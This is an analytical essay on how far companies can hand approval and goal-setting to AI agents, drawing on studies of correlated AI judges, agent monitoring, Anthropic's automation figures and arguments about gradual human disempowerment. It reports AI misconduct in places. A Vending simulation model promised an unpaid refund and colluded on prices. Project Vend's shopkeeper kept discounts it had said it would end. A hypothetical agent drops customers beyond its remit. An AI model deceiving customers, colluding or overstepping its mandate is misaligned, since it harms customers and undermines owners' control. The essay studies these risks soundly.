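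Several researchers have measured how often AI judges make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge, for example, whether one sentence follows from another. A formula from survey statistics gives the number of fully independent judges that would be worth as much as the panel:

number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation of their errors).

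The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. With that correlation, even a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they still disagreed with the majority of 100 people 9 percent of the time. People disagree about many of the sentences, so some of these cases may be matters of opinion rather than errors. Kohli estimates that human panels are about twice as independent.

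Other panels have done only slightly better. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten AI judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labeling for online shops, 21 were worth about 2.6. The SynthAVE panel still beat each of its members, but in Kohli's tests the best single judge roughly matched or beat the panel. Adding a different kind of AI judge doesn't necessarily help, because *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even its errors were correlated with those of language models.

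*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models are more likely to make the same errors when they are more accurate or come from the same developer. If a company uses one vendor's best model both to do the work and to review it, the review may therefore miss the model's own errors.

Having a different model do the second review may help somewhat. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 programs, tutorials and scripts written by Anthropic's Claude, with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by Claude found 43 percent of the errors, while one by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 57 percent. However, the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, not from using a different model. The study was small, and software decided which findings counted.

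AI can also catch its own mistakes when it reviews its work. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models reviewed 89 cases in which their own code had provable security flaws, and they flagged 70. Every case was flawed, though, so a model that flagged everything would have had a perfect score.

In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude models review 90 code changes by AI agents at low, medium and high effort. All 90 changes had passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. Even the best of the nine combinations of model and effort accepted 45 percent of the wrong changes. On average, the reviewers also rejected about 9 percent of the correct ones. Shen and Zhang work for a company whose product uses AI review, which makes this unflattering result easier to believe.

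Such a reviewer is still useful. By the same standard, about one in six changes that pass the usual tests for this software is wrong. If a reviewer accepted 45 percent of the wrong ones and rejected 9 percent of the good ones, about one in eleven of the changes it accepted would be wrong. A review by the largest model cost about nine cents, so it is probably worth buying as a filter, but not as the last check on a change that could delete patients' records.

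Better instructions might help more than better reviewers. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the written request may not have required what the stricter test checked, in which case a reviewer would have had no clear reason to reject them. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that without an outside specification, an AI reviewer checks the code against itself rather than against what people intended.

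The missile programs support this. Ron and colleagues found 429 tests on which at least two programs failed together, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent. Many programs calculated the circle through three points when they needed the smallest circle containing them. Others failed because the specification was ambiguous about angles. Yet when three programs voted on each answer, the average number of failures per million tests fell from 387 to 131. Agreement between AI systems is therefore useful evidence, though much weaker than it would be if the systems failed independently.

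### More people, better summaries and insurance

A company can also hire more reviewers. If agents send 60 requests an hour and each reviewer can handle ten, it needs at least seven reviewers to keep the queue from growing, and 13 if the agents double their output. Requests wait less if reviewers share a queue. If two reviewers have separate queues that each receive nine requests an hour, a request takes an hour on average, including the wait. With one shared queue, it takes 32 minutes, because neither reviewer sits idle while the other has a backlog. But both must then be able to judge every kind of request. A company can instead run fewer agents. Osmani thinks the right number is however many a person can properly review, which for most people is a low single-digit number. This protects quality but reduces output.

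Summaries save reading time if they contain whatever would change the decision. If a summary leaves out the decisive fact one time in 20, the reader can't recover it by reading the summary more carefully. Relying on a summary by the agent that did the work is especially risky, because an agent that misunderstood the task will probably repeat the misunderstanding in its summary. A reviewer can ask for more specific information, such as which actions are irreversible and where the agent departed from its plan. The company can also test the summaries by planting an important fact in the source material and checking whether the summary includes it.

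A buyer with insurance or a guarantee may not need to check the work at all. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to sell agents' work with a promise to pay if it goes wrong, which they call "Liability-as-a-Service". Suppose a vendor guarantees yearly tax summaries for dental practices, and one in 100 has an error that costs $5,000. Without checking, the guarantee costs the vendor an average of $50 a summary. A $20 check that catches 90 percent of the errors would reduce the vendor's total cost to $25 a summary. Liability therefore shifts checking to a company that has a reason to do it well and can spread the cost of good tools over many customers.

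Insurers depend on losses not all happening at once. If 10,000 insured companies use the same model, one flaw could cost each of them $100,000 in the same year, and the insurer would owe $1 billion. Insurance also works only if victims can prove what caused the harm and if money can make up for it, but a payment can't make patients' leaked records private again.

### Work that resists criteria

More reviewers and better summaries help people approve results. The other methods mostly reduce the need for approval, but someone still has to decide in advance what counts as serious, how large a refund can be, how many faults to tolerate or what exactly a proof should prove. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to become a "sandwich", with human intent on top, machine execution in the middle, and human verification and responsibility at the bottom. Methods that reduce the need for approval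 shift human work from the bottom layer to the top.

Writing criteria is worth the time when the same criteria apply to thousands of cases. It works badly when people only know what they want once they see it. The owners of the invoicing company could spend a week writing criteria for a logo and still reject the first ten logos that meet them. The same is true of much design and writing, and of research where the result changes the question.

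These methods also work poorly for decisions that a company makes only once. Owners considering whether to buy a competitor have no earlier cases to turn into a rule and nothing to sample. They can't easily reverse the purchase, and they may not know for years whether it was right. Agents can prepare the analysis cheaply, but checking it may cost more than the company can afford. Catalini and colleagues call such work the "Runaway Risk Zone".

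Relationships are hard to reduce to criteria for a different reason. Bolling, who runs a company that sells technology for investor relations, gives the example of deciding which customer needs a phone call instead of another automated email. An agent might learn to predict this quite well, but part of the call's value may be that a person noticed the problem and took the time to call. A rule that triggers the call would remove some of that value.

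Even where criteria work, people need to see some of the results to write good criteria. An owner who never reads the payment reminders may not think to forbid rude ones. She should probably read a few every week, even if her agents rarely make mistakes, to find out what she forgot to ask for.

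## Delegating the choice of goals

Someone who has to write criteria for agents can ask AI to write them. The owner who forgot to forbid rude payment reminders could tell an agent to work out what a good reminder sounds like and then follow its own answer. This is goal delegation, in which AI chooses the criteria or the ends as well as the means. In the most extreme case, AI decides whether the company should sell invoicing software at all.

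### From fixing a bug to choosing a business

A company can hand over the four kinds of decision one at a time. At the invoicing company, the instructions might change like this:

| Instruction | What the agent takes over | What the owners still decide |
|---|---|---|
| "Fix this bug" | Approval of its own steps and results | How to fix it, what counts as fixed, and that it matters |
| "Reduce complaints" | The plan | What counts as a complaint, and that fewer is better |
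| "Decide what good service is" | The criteria | That the company sells invoicing software to dentists |
| "Decide what business to be in" | The goal | Whether to keep using the agent |

With the first instruction, the agent tests its repair and releases it without asking anyone. Anthropic already handles most approvals of its own agents' actions roughly this way. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a monitoring system checks actions before agents take them. In August 2026 it covered more than a billion agent decisions and blocked about one action in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for review, and about 50 of those reach a person. People can delegate this much approval without delegating any goals, as long as they decide what the monitors look for.

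"Reduce complaints" leaves the method open, so the agent might rewrite the help pages or repair the feature that annoys dentists most. "Decide what good service is" also leaves the goal open. Suppose the agent can either answer every question within five minutes and solve 70 percent of them, or take two hours and solve 95 percent. Neither option is simply correct, and the agent chooses between them. With the last instruction, the agent might find that vets pay more than dentists and move the company out of dentistry.

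Companies take people through similar stages. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that new employees at the company get tasks, such as repairing an export button. With more experience they get problems, such as finding out why a network slows down, and the most senior people decide what a team should build next quarter. But a senior engineer has spent years learning what colleagues and customers care about, much of which nobody has written down for an agent to read.

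A company can also delegate part of the choice of goals before it delegates approvals. It might let AI write the criteria for a job and still interview every candidate itself. The interviewers might not notice the change, because they'd be as busy as before.

### Every loose instruction leaves criteria to fill in

The stages are less distinct in practice than in a table. Suppose the company has 8,000 customers who send 200 complaints a month, and the owners tell an agent to reduce complaints. Fixing how the software rounds tax would cut the number to 120. The agent also finds that half of all complaints come from 400 customers with unusual billing arrangements, so ending their contracts would cut complaints to 100. Ending the contracts is the better plan by the only measure the owners gave. But the agent would then be deciding whom the company serves, when the owners thought they were delegating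 only the choice of a plan.

They could have ruled this out by saying that no customer may be dropped. But the agent might then make the complaint form harder to find, and they'd need another rule. A good agent would probably ask before doing either, but if an instruction leaves 20 such points undecided and each takes three minutes to settle, the owners spend an hour on a request that took ten seconds to type. They will sensibly let the agent decide most of these points.

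The same difficulty came up when Anthropic (2025) interviewed 53 of its engineers and researchers. One engineer, who called it the "cold start problem", said that Claude lacked much of what they knew about how the team's code worked, and that writing the perfect prompt could take longer than doing the job.

So nearly every instruction leaves some criteria to the agent, and most of this delegation is harmless. It matters when the owners would have objected to the agent's choice if they had known about it. They could ask the agent to report which three of the choices left to it changed the result most. This would reveal the 400 cancelled contracts if the agent recognized the cancellation as a choice rather than an obvious step.

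### The argument that people will hand over goals

Nothing so far implies that a company will go all the way to the last instruction. The argument that it will has four premises:

1. Once agents plan, execute and check, choosing goals becomes the slowest step.
2. AI's proposals for goals become as good as people's by the measures that organizations use.
3. Asking AI for a proposal costs almost nothing.
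4. People accept most of the proposals, and accepting becomes the default.

If all four hold, AI ends up choosing most goals even though no one decided that it should. People may still sign the strategy each year, but they no longer have real authority over it.

**Choosing goals becomes the slowest step.** Suppose a project takes 100 hours, five of them spent choosing the goal. If agents reduce the other 95 hours to two, choosing the goal takes five of the remaining seven hours, or 71 percent. Anyone who wants to go faster will next try to shorten that step. *When AI builds itself* describes this shift in research, where running experiments takes almost no human time and the question becomes which experiments are worth running.

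Still, a company can't always remove a slow step. Owners want someone to answer for the company's direction, and the law requires it. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires every director to be a natural person. These demands protect directors' formal authority much better than their real authority, because a board can quickly vote to adopt a strategy that AI wrote, and that will usually satisfy the law. Personal liability gives directors a reason to read the strategy first, though putting their names on denials did not ensure that Cigna's doctors reviewed them.

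Goals also last longer than plans. A company that spends two weeks choosing a direction for the next three years loses little by being slow. The pressure to delegate is much stronger where goals are small and chosen often, such as which feature to build this week, so I expect delegation to begin there.

**AI's proposals become as good as people's by the measures used.** Most of the evidence is about choosing means rather than goals. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked Claude models what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The best model of November 2025 won 51 percent of the time, and the best of April 2026 won 64 percent. These figures show that newer models choose better next steps than older ones,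 but not that Claude has better judgment than the researchers, because Anthropic chose moments when the person was known to have gone wrong.

In another experiment, agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's full ability. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing, although the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, so the result is little evidence of whether the agents would have picked a problem worth solving.

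It's hard to see what a similar test of goals would measure, because goals aren't right or wrong in the way that plans are. A plan can be judged by whether it achieves its goal, but a goal can only be judged against some further goal or what people care about. Suppose vets would bring in $2 million a year and dentists $1.5 million, but the owners started the company because one of them used to run a dental practice and wanted to make that work less miserable. An AI that recommends vets would be right about the money, but it would be assuming that money is the owners' main goal.

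How much this objection protects people depends on the organization. If shareholders want only profit, choosing what business to be in is a question about means, and AI could turn out to be better at it than any board. A family firm, a charity or a city council has several competing goals, and there is no measure for deciding how to trade them off. Anthropic suspects that choosing good research problems may be one more skill that models lack for a time and then acquire. That is plausible for research with an agreed purpose, but much less plausible for deciding what the purpose should be.

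An owner can get ten strategies from AI for the price of a coffee. Reading them properly might take five hours, though, so they add to the owner's queue of decisions unless the owner also lets AI rank them. Delegating the ranking matters more than delegating the proposals, because whoever ranks the strategies has to apply some criterion of a good one.

People may not want to delegate the choice of goals, because many of them like choosing. One engineer told Anthropic that they were least likely to use Claude for the tasks that excited them most. On average, staff said they wouldn't have enjoyed 44 percent of the work they did with its help. If people hand over the dull decisions first, founders will probably keep choosing their company's purpose for a long time, while a department head who dreads annual planning may be glad to delegate it. But people who enjoy making a decision can keep it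 for that reason only while they control who makes it.

Another engineer in the same interviews compared Claude to Google Maps. The engineer first used the app only for unknown routes, then for the last mile of familiar ones, and now uses it for the daily commute, trusting that it has considered all the options. The comparison shows how good experience can lead people to accept suggestions by default, though the engineer still chooses the destination.

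A company can pass that limit in small steps. Suppose an agent proposes each quarter to move 5 percent of the remaining customer support budget into sales, and the owners agree every time because the change is minor and the reasons are good. After eight quarters, support has lost 34 percent of its original budget, although the owners never considered whether to make a cut of that size.

If the agent then treats those eight approvals as evidence that the owners care little about support, it will make more proposals like the ones they approved. But a goal that someone states or accepts can be poor evidence of what they want. They may have been in a hurry or thought the proposal was temporary. This is a good reason to distrust a record of approvals, though it also counts against goals that people set on their own. An owner who says she wants growth and turns down every large customer may not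 know what she wants. An AI that has read five years of her decisions might describe it better than she can, though she would still have to decide whether she wants to live by that description.

Of the four premises, two already hold to some degree. Asking AI to propose goals is easy, and choosing goals is becoming the slowest step in at least some research. The other two are much less certain, and they support each other. People will accept proposals by default only if the proposals seem good, and the proposals will seem good partly because people judge them by measures that AI can meet.

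### Who decides at an AI company

Anthropic has published three sets of figures on how far this delegation has gone. For the earliest, in August 2025, it surveyed 132 engineers and researchers and examined how they used its coding agent. They consistently kept for themselves strategic thinking and design decisions that needed "taste" or knowledge of the organization. More than half said they could fully delegate at most 20 percent of their work. Yet design and planning had grown from 1 to 10 percent of the agent's usage in about six months, and many described the boundary between what they delegated and what they kept as a "moving target".

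That growth was in planning's share of agent use, so it doesn't mean that staff gave a tenth of their planning to AI. Someone who asks for three possible designs and rejects them all still adds to that share. The models of that time were also much weaker than today's, so the survey is useful mainly as an early indication of which decisions people were most reluctant to give up.

Anthropic's 2026 analysis of 400,000 coding sessions gives a more direct measure. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and credited them to the user or to Claude. It credited users with 70 percent of planning decisions and Claude with 30 percent. Planning decisions include goals (what to do), plans (which approach to take) and criteria (what counts as done), so the figure can't distinguish a user who let Claude choose a method from one who let it decide when the work was finished.

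The analysis also left out sessions that run without a person, a substantial share of usage in which Claude presumably makes more of the decisions. The model that classified sessions for the analysis found no clear goal in 7.7 percent of them. Some of those users may have been looking for a goal, which is a reasonable way to use an agent but gives the agent more influence over the goal they find.

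The most widely reported figure is that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. It comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published that September. Researchers took about 15,000 tasks from work records, internal messages and other documents, then grouped them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the finest level. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate instance of Claude rated AI's part in it on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy.

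Reports differ on what "led" means. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, explains it as AI making more consequential decisions, such as which direction to take research. 吕 (2026), in *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品*, defines it more narrowly, as a person setting a high-level goal, Claude doing most of the work from start to finish, and people supervising, checking and making the final decision. In the example, a data pipeline fails overnight, and an engineer gives Claude the error report and tells it to fix the problem. Claude finds the cause, writes and tests a repair, reruns the pipeline and writes an explanation.

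Under the narrower definition, the 26 percent is mostly delegation of plans. The engineer decided that the pipeline should work again, and everyone agrees on what a working pipeline is. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

The rise from under 1 percent is also less dramatic than it looks if many tasks in February were just below the boundary between collaborating and leading, since a small improvement could have moved many of them across at once. 吕 notes that Anthropic admits this boundary is subjective, and more than 90 percent of the work was at least collaborative by August. A share of the work also doesn't show who makes the most important decisions, since choosing a research direction might take one meeting and determine the purpose of thousands of other tasks.

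An outside evaluation supports this. METR, an organization that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's research from August to October 2026. Globaia, summarizing the findings, reports that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the gain came from AI that helped researchers, and AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

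### AI as a strategist

Experiments on strategy test something closer to the choice of a goal. In a 2024 study, Felipe Csaszar, Harsh Ketkar and Hyunjin Kim compared language models with entrepreneurs and investors. The models wrote and evaluated business plans about as well as the humans did. That supports the premise about quality, but the measure was what investors thought of a plan. Investors are often wrong about which companies will succeed, so a model that has learned to write what they like could score well without having good judgment about strategy.

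In a field experiment in Kenya, Nicholas Otis, Rembrand Koning and colleagues gave some of 640 small-business owners an AI mentor on WhatsApp and the rest an ordinary business guide. After several months, the mentor had made no difference on average. But owners whose businesses were doing well before the experiment did about 15 percent better with it, and those whose businesses were doing badly did about 8 percent worse. The weaker group seems to have asked for help with harder problems.

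The mentor ran on GPT-4, which is far behind current models, so better advice might remove the losses. The experiment is still relevant to delegation because all these owners chose what to ask and which suggestions to follow. If the results depend on those choices, the people who would gain the most from a good strategist may also be the least able to recognize one.

### Shops run by AI

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In this trial, called Project Vend, the model chose the stock, set prices, ordered from suppliers and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work. Its instructions were to make a profit and avoid bankruptcy.

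The shop lost money. The model ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online. After an employee jokingly asked for a metal cube, it started a line of them and sold them for less than it had paid. It gave discounts to Anthropic's staff, who were nearly all of its customers. When someone pointed out that this made little sense, it announced an end to the discounts but resumed them within days.

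Most of these were failures of execution, but the discounts look more like a problem with the goal. People had told the model to make a profit, but it acted as if it also had to please whoever was talking to it, a second goal that apparently came from its training.

A second phase, with newer models, did much better, and weeks in which the shop sold at a loss became rare. Anthropic also added an AI chief executive to set goals for the AI shopkeeper. The chief executive turned down more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently, but it granted about eight times as many. Anthropic attributed most of the improvement to better tools and procedures. An AI manager that shares the shopkeeper's tendency to please evidently doesn't correct it, much as an AI reviewer may miss the errors of a similar model.

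More capable models can fail in the opposite direction. In early 2026, Andon Labs tested Claude Opus 4.6 in a simulation of a vending machine business, with instructions to do whatever it took to have as much money as possible after a year. It earned more than earlier models, but it also promised a customer a refund it never paid, and in a version with competitors it arranged with them to keep prices up. The owners of a real business probably would not have added "and deal honestly" to the instructions, because they would have assumed it. No real customers lost money, and the model may have behaved this way because it detected that the customers were simulated.

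In all of these trials, people decided that there should be a shop and that it should make money. None of the trials tested whether an AI would have chosen a sensible business. A better trial would give an agent a budget and a group of owners with different wishes, and let it choose the business. The owners would be asked a year later whether they were glad of the choice, because profit alone would be a poor measure of it.

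### Value judgments in private conversations

People also ask AI what they ought to care about. In a study published in early 2026, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues used AI to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their values. For example, a user might ask whether a partner's behavior is manipulative, accept Claude's answer, and have it write the breakup message.

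Severe potential for distorted value judgments appeared in about one conversation in 2,100, or about 480 in every million. The rate was about one in 1,300 for false beliefs and about one in 6,000 for distorted actions. Milder cases were much more common, and rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

The study measured the potential for harm and usually had no data on what people did afterwards. The AI that rated the conversations also had to guess users' values from the text. Someone who asks for a verdict may already have reached it and want the courage to act on it. Because these were private conversations with one company's product, the rates can't be applied to managers who ask an agent for a strategy.

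Mitchell and colleagues point out that users tended to rate these conversations favorably. This weakens the objection that people will keep choosing their own goals because they want to, since some people seem to like being told what to choose. A company that trains its models on users' ratings could therefore make the problem worse without intending to.

Most people don't use AI this way. In another Anthropic study, reported on the investment platform Webull, people set the direction in nearly three quarters of conversations and usually adapted Claude's answers before using them. The researchers added that users differed in how much of the answers they understood. Someone who sets the direction at the start can still end up with a goal that came from Claude's answer.

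A simple precaution would be to write down a goal before asking AI for one. If the owners of the invoicing company did this each quarter, they could see how often they changed their minds after reading the AI's proposal, and whether they still thought the change was an improvement a year later.

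## The argument that people lose control step by step

The owners of one company can keep choosing their own goals. But if a competitor lets AI choose and grows faster as a result, the owners may have to do the same or go out of business. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this worry from companies to whole societies. They argue that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, the state and culture without any AI seizing power, because each step would make sense to whoever took it. Their argument has roughly these premises:

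1. Institutions serve people partly because they need people's work and decisions.
2. AI becomes a more competitive choice than people for both.
3. Organizations that keep people in decisions lose to those that don't.
4. The economy, the state and culture pass this pressure on to one another.
5. People then lose their influence for good.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a similar argument earlier, in *What failure looks like* (2019). He thought a sudden takeover was unlikely, but expected machine learning to make society much better at getting what it can measure, which could cause a "slow-rolling catastrophe" if the measures leave out what people care about. The agent that reduces complaints by dropping the customers who complain is a small example. Kulveit and colleagues go further and argue that people could lose influence even if every AI system did what its user asked.

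### Do institutions serve people because they need them?

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. Kulveit and colleagues think people have even more influence because institutions can't run without them. Companies need workers, so they pay them, and the workers then spend the money on things they want. In the United States, about 60 percent of GDP goes to labor, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of GDP. States, even dictatorships, need taxpayers, soldiers, guards and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate.

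The best evidence for this premise comes from states that rely on oil revenue. They depend less on taxes, and political scientists have found that they can more easily ignore their citizens. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. Retired people are another partial exception, because employers don't need their work, yet many democracies treat them well, probably because they vote. A defender of the premise could answer that pensioners live in states that still depend on everyone else's work, and that no country has tried doing without nearly all of its people's work.

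*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* instead questions whether institutions serve people well enough today for anyone to notice and correct a drift. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that institutions are "fairly aligned" with what people want. If even that overstates it, the danger is closer than they think, and remedies that rely on governments are less promising.

The premise is plausible if it means that institutions would have one less reason to serve people. Showing that votes, laws and habits have little effect without that reason would take much more evidence.

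### Slow adoption and jobs in control

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved on to harder ones. A calculator does arithmetic, but a person has to know which numbers to enter. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to do both, which could leave people with no harder tasks to move on to. AI also has advantages that don't depend on better judgment. A company can copy a trained system for the cost of the computing, and the copies can work all night.

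The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect this to go slowly. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) restates the thesis of their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity. They argue that AI affects society when people deploy it, and that better models can't remove many of the things that slow deployment. They divide the process into four stages, each with its own limits on how fast it can go. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example of each stage. Language models are a method, an AI code editor is a product, individuals making simple apps with it are early adoption, and changes in organizations, laws and habits are adaptation.

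The last stage can take decades. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, although the harm from the delay is obvious. Radiology also shows how poorly technical ability predicts jobs. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists. According to Prospect, by 2025 the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, was using more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employed 55 percent more radiologists than in 2016. One growing hospital group is weak evidence, but it shows that an employer can adopt AI heavily and still want more people.

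Some of the guide's judgments are out of date. It said AI research was nowhere close to AI that improves itself, but a year later Anthropic estimated that Claude was leading 26 percent of the company's research and development. Narayanan and Kapoor say their thesis would survive such progress because the limits they describe are outside the AI systems. The thesis would be harder to defend if hospitals, courts and ministries began to change as quickly as software companies have.

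Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to stay in charge. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, they believe controlling AI will make up a growing share of people's jobs. They think this control isn't especially hard and doesn't require first solving the problem of giving AI the right goals. One reason to doubt this is that most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command. But Narayanan and Kapoor could point to spending limits, random checks and restricted permissions, which work without a person approving every step.

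Kulveit and colleagues say that their scenario doesn't require a sudden advance, so slow adoption doesn't refute it. But slow adoption does give people more time to notice a problem and respond. The two sides therefore disagree more about whether institutions will use that time well than about speed.

### Does competition punish firms that keep people in decisions?

The argument depends most on competition, because without it any organization that disliked handing over decisions could stop. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make faster and better decisions about investments, suppliers and budgets. Companies with strict human oversight would then be at a disadvantage, perhaps one too large to survive, against those "willing to cede substantial control to AI systems". Critch and Russell (2023), whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, add that automated companies may prefer to deal with one another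 because such deals close sooner. A company that takes two days to approve an order could lose business even if its decisions were better.

Paul Cheek, a senior lecturer at MIT Sloan School of Management, makes the case to managers in a 2026 book. In an extract, MIT Sloan's *‘No One Works Here’ urges firms to replace human bottlenecks*, he writes that the companies most likely to fall behind are those that insist on a human in the loop for decisions "a machine could have made yesterday". He limits this to decisions that might not need a person, which makes the claim almost true by definition, because few would defend paying someone to make a decision that doesn't need them. Identifying those decisions is harder, and the extract doesn't measure how much any company gained by removing people from them.

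Kulveit and colleagues don't measure whether companies that require less human approval take customers from otherwise similar companies that require more, and nobody else seems to have shown that they do. The closest evidence is about single decisions, such as the slightly worse results when managers can overrule a hiring test.

The size of the advantage matters a great deal. Suppose careful companies have 90 percent of a market and grow 5 percent a year, while companies that leave decisions to AI have 10 percent and grow 10 percent a year. The second group would need 47 years to reach half the market. If it grew 50 percent a year, it would need about six. At 10 percent growth, the group would have no lasting advantage if each of its companies had a 4.5 percent chance every year of a failure that put it out of business.

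Companies can also copy a successful rival long before it takes half their market, so the pressure may act faster than this, although they can copy a rival's caution too. A failure only holds a company back if the company bears the loss, so leaving work unchecked can remain profitable where customers bear most of the harm.

#### The fall from 75 to 56 percent

In surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat, the share of companies that let AI agents change live systems without human review, or planned to, fell from 75 percent in July 2026 to 56 percent in August (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). If competition were already pushing people out of decisions, that share should be rising.

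These figures cover only respondents whose organizations use autonomous agents. They combine organizations that already allow certain changes based on automated tests alone with those building systems to allow this within a year. In August, 32 percent already allowed it and 24 percent were building the systems. The 32 percent allowed it only for specific low-risk agents or changes, so very few of these organizations let agents act without restriction. Over the same month, the share that expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20 to 42 percent.

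The August survey had 140 respondents, and 16 percent of their organizations had no autonomous agents, so the 56 percent is a share of about 118 people. Each survey drew on a separate group of VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, so the samples weren't random. If they had been, and July's survey was about as large, the fall of 19 points would have a margin of error of about 12 points. August's group included more people with the final say over AI purchases, 53 percent compared with 44 in July. That can't explain the fall, because these buyers were more willing than the others to skip human review. Among them, the share fell from 88 to 61 percent.

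The July figure may also have been unusually high. Machine Learning Times describes an earlier survey in the series in which about two thirds of companies allowed unreviewed changes or were working towards them, but only one in twenty fully trusted automated tests. Many companies were evidently ready to rely on tests that they didn't fully trust, which fits the competition premise.

By August, 61 percent of companies that tested agents before release said that at least one agent or AI feature had passed the tests and then failed a customer within the past year. Plumb cautions that the survey doesn't establish why companies became more careful. If these failures were the reason, competition can favor human approval, because customers leave companies whose agents fail them. This protection lasts only as long as people catch failures that machines miss, and Anthropic's automatic check already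 catches far more dangerous commands than the testers did.

So the surveys are evidence that the pressure doesn't always push in one direction, but they are of little use for predicting what companies will do once agents fail less often.

#### Where everyone has to wait

A rule that applies to every competitor can remove the disadvantage of being slow. If the law requires a doctor to approve each refusal to pay for treatment, an insurer that employs enough doctors loses nothing to a rival that must do the same. Many sectors have such rules, and Europe's legal oversight duties will add more.

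Kulveit and colleagues expect such rules to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more money a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it, and they may follow its wording while still delegating the decision. Cigna's doctors, for example, signed every denial. Countries that enforce their rules strictly may also fall behind those that don't, and the most powerful economies could then be those whose people have the least influence.

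Competition also puts less pressure on companies to let AI choose their goals than to let it handle approvals. If the four owners of the invoicing company meet for one day a month to choose its direction, they spend a total of 48 working days a year, about a fifth of one full-time job. A competitor that let AI choose its direction would gain very little unless AI chose better goals.

### Can competitors agree to slow down?

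Competition can force companies into a choice they all regret. Suppose two companies can each keep careful human oversight or drop it to go faster. The table shows one company's yearly profit in millions of dollars.

| | The other is careful | The other is fast |
|---|---|---|
| This company is careful | 10 | 4 |
| This company is fast | 12 | 6 |

Each company earns $2 million more by going fast, whatever the other does. Both therefore go fast and earn $6 million each, when they could have earned $10 million each by being careful. A fine of $3 million for going fast would change this, because each would then earn more by being careful, whatever the other did. The companies might even ask for the fine themselves. But if one of them is in a country that doesn't collect it, that company will go fast, and the careful one will earn $4 million and probably start lobbying against the fine.

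AI developers are in a similar position, because one that holds back on automation to preserve human oversight risks falling behind one that doesn't. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 443*, describes a report on a July 2025 workshop about automating AI research. The report predicts that human oversight of the research "would likely decline" as AI does more of it.

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September, with support from the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined a law for the leading developers. It would require risk assessments and outside testing,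 place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

How much the wait slows progress depends on what developers do in the meantime. If each model takes 180 days to build with the help of the previous one, a 75-day wait lengthens the cycle to 255 days and slows progress by about 29 percent. The wait slows progress much less if researchers get nearly as much done during it with the older model.

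Forecasters at the AI Futures Project modeled a different measure, Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), they estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. A legally required wait for every leading developer could postpone them much longer, though developers in other countries would still have to take part.

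David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. The objection has some merit, because Anthropic can afford assessments and evaluators that a smaller rival might not be able to. But a company can benefit from a rule that also protects everyone else, as both companies in the table would benefit from the fine. It would help to know whether the rule would still slow Anthropic down if Anthropic had no competitors.

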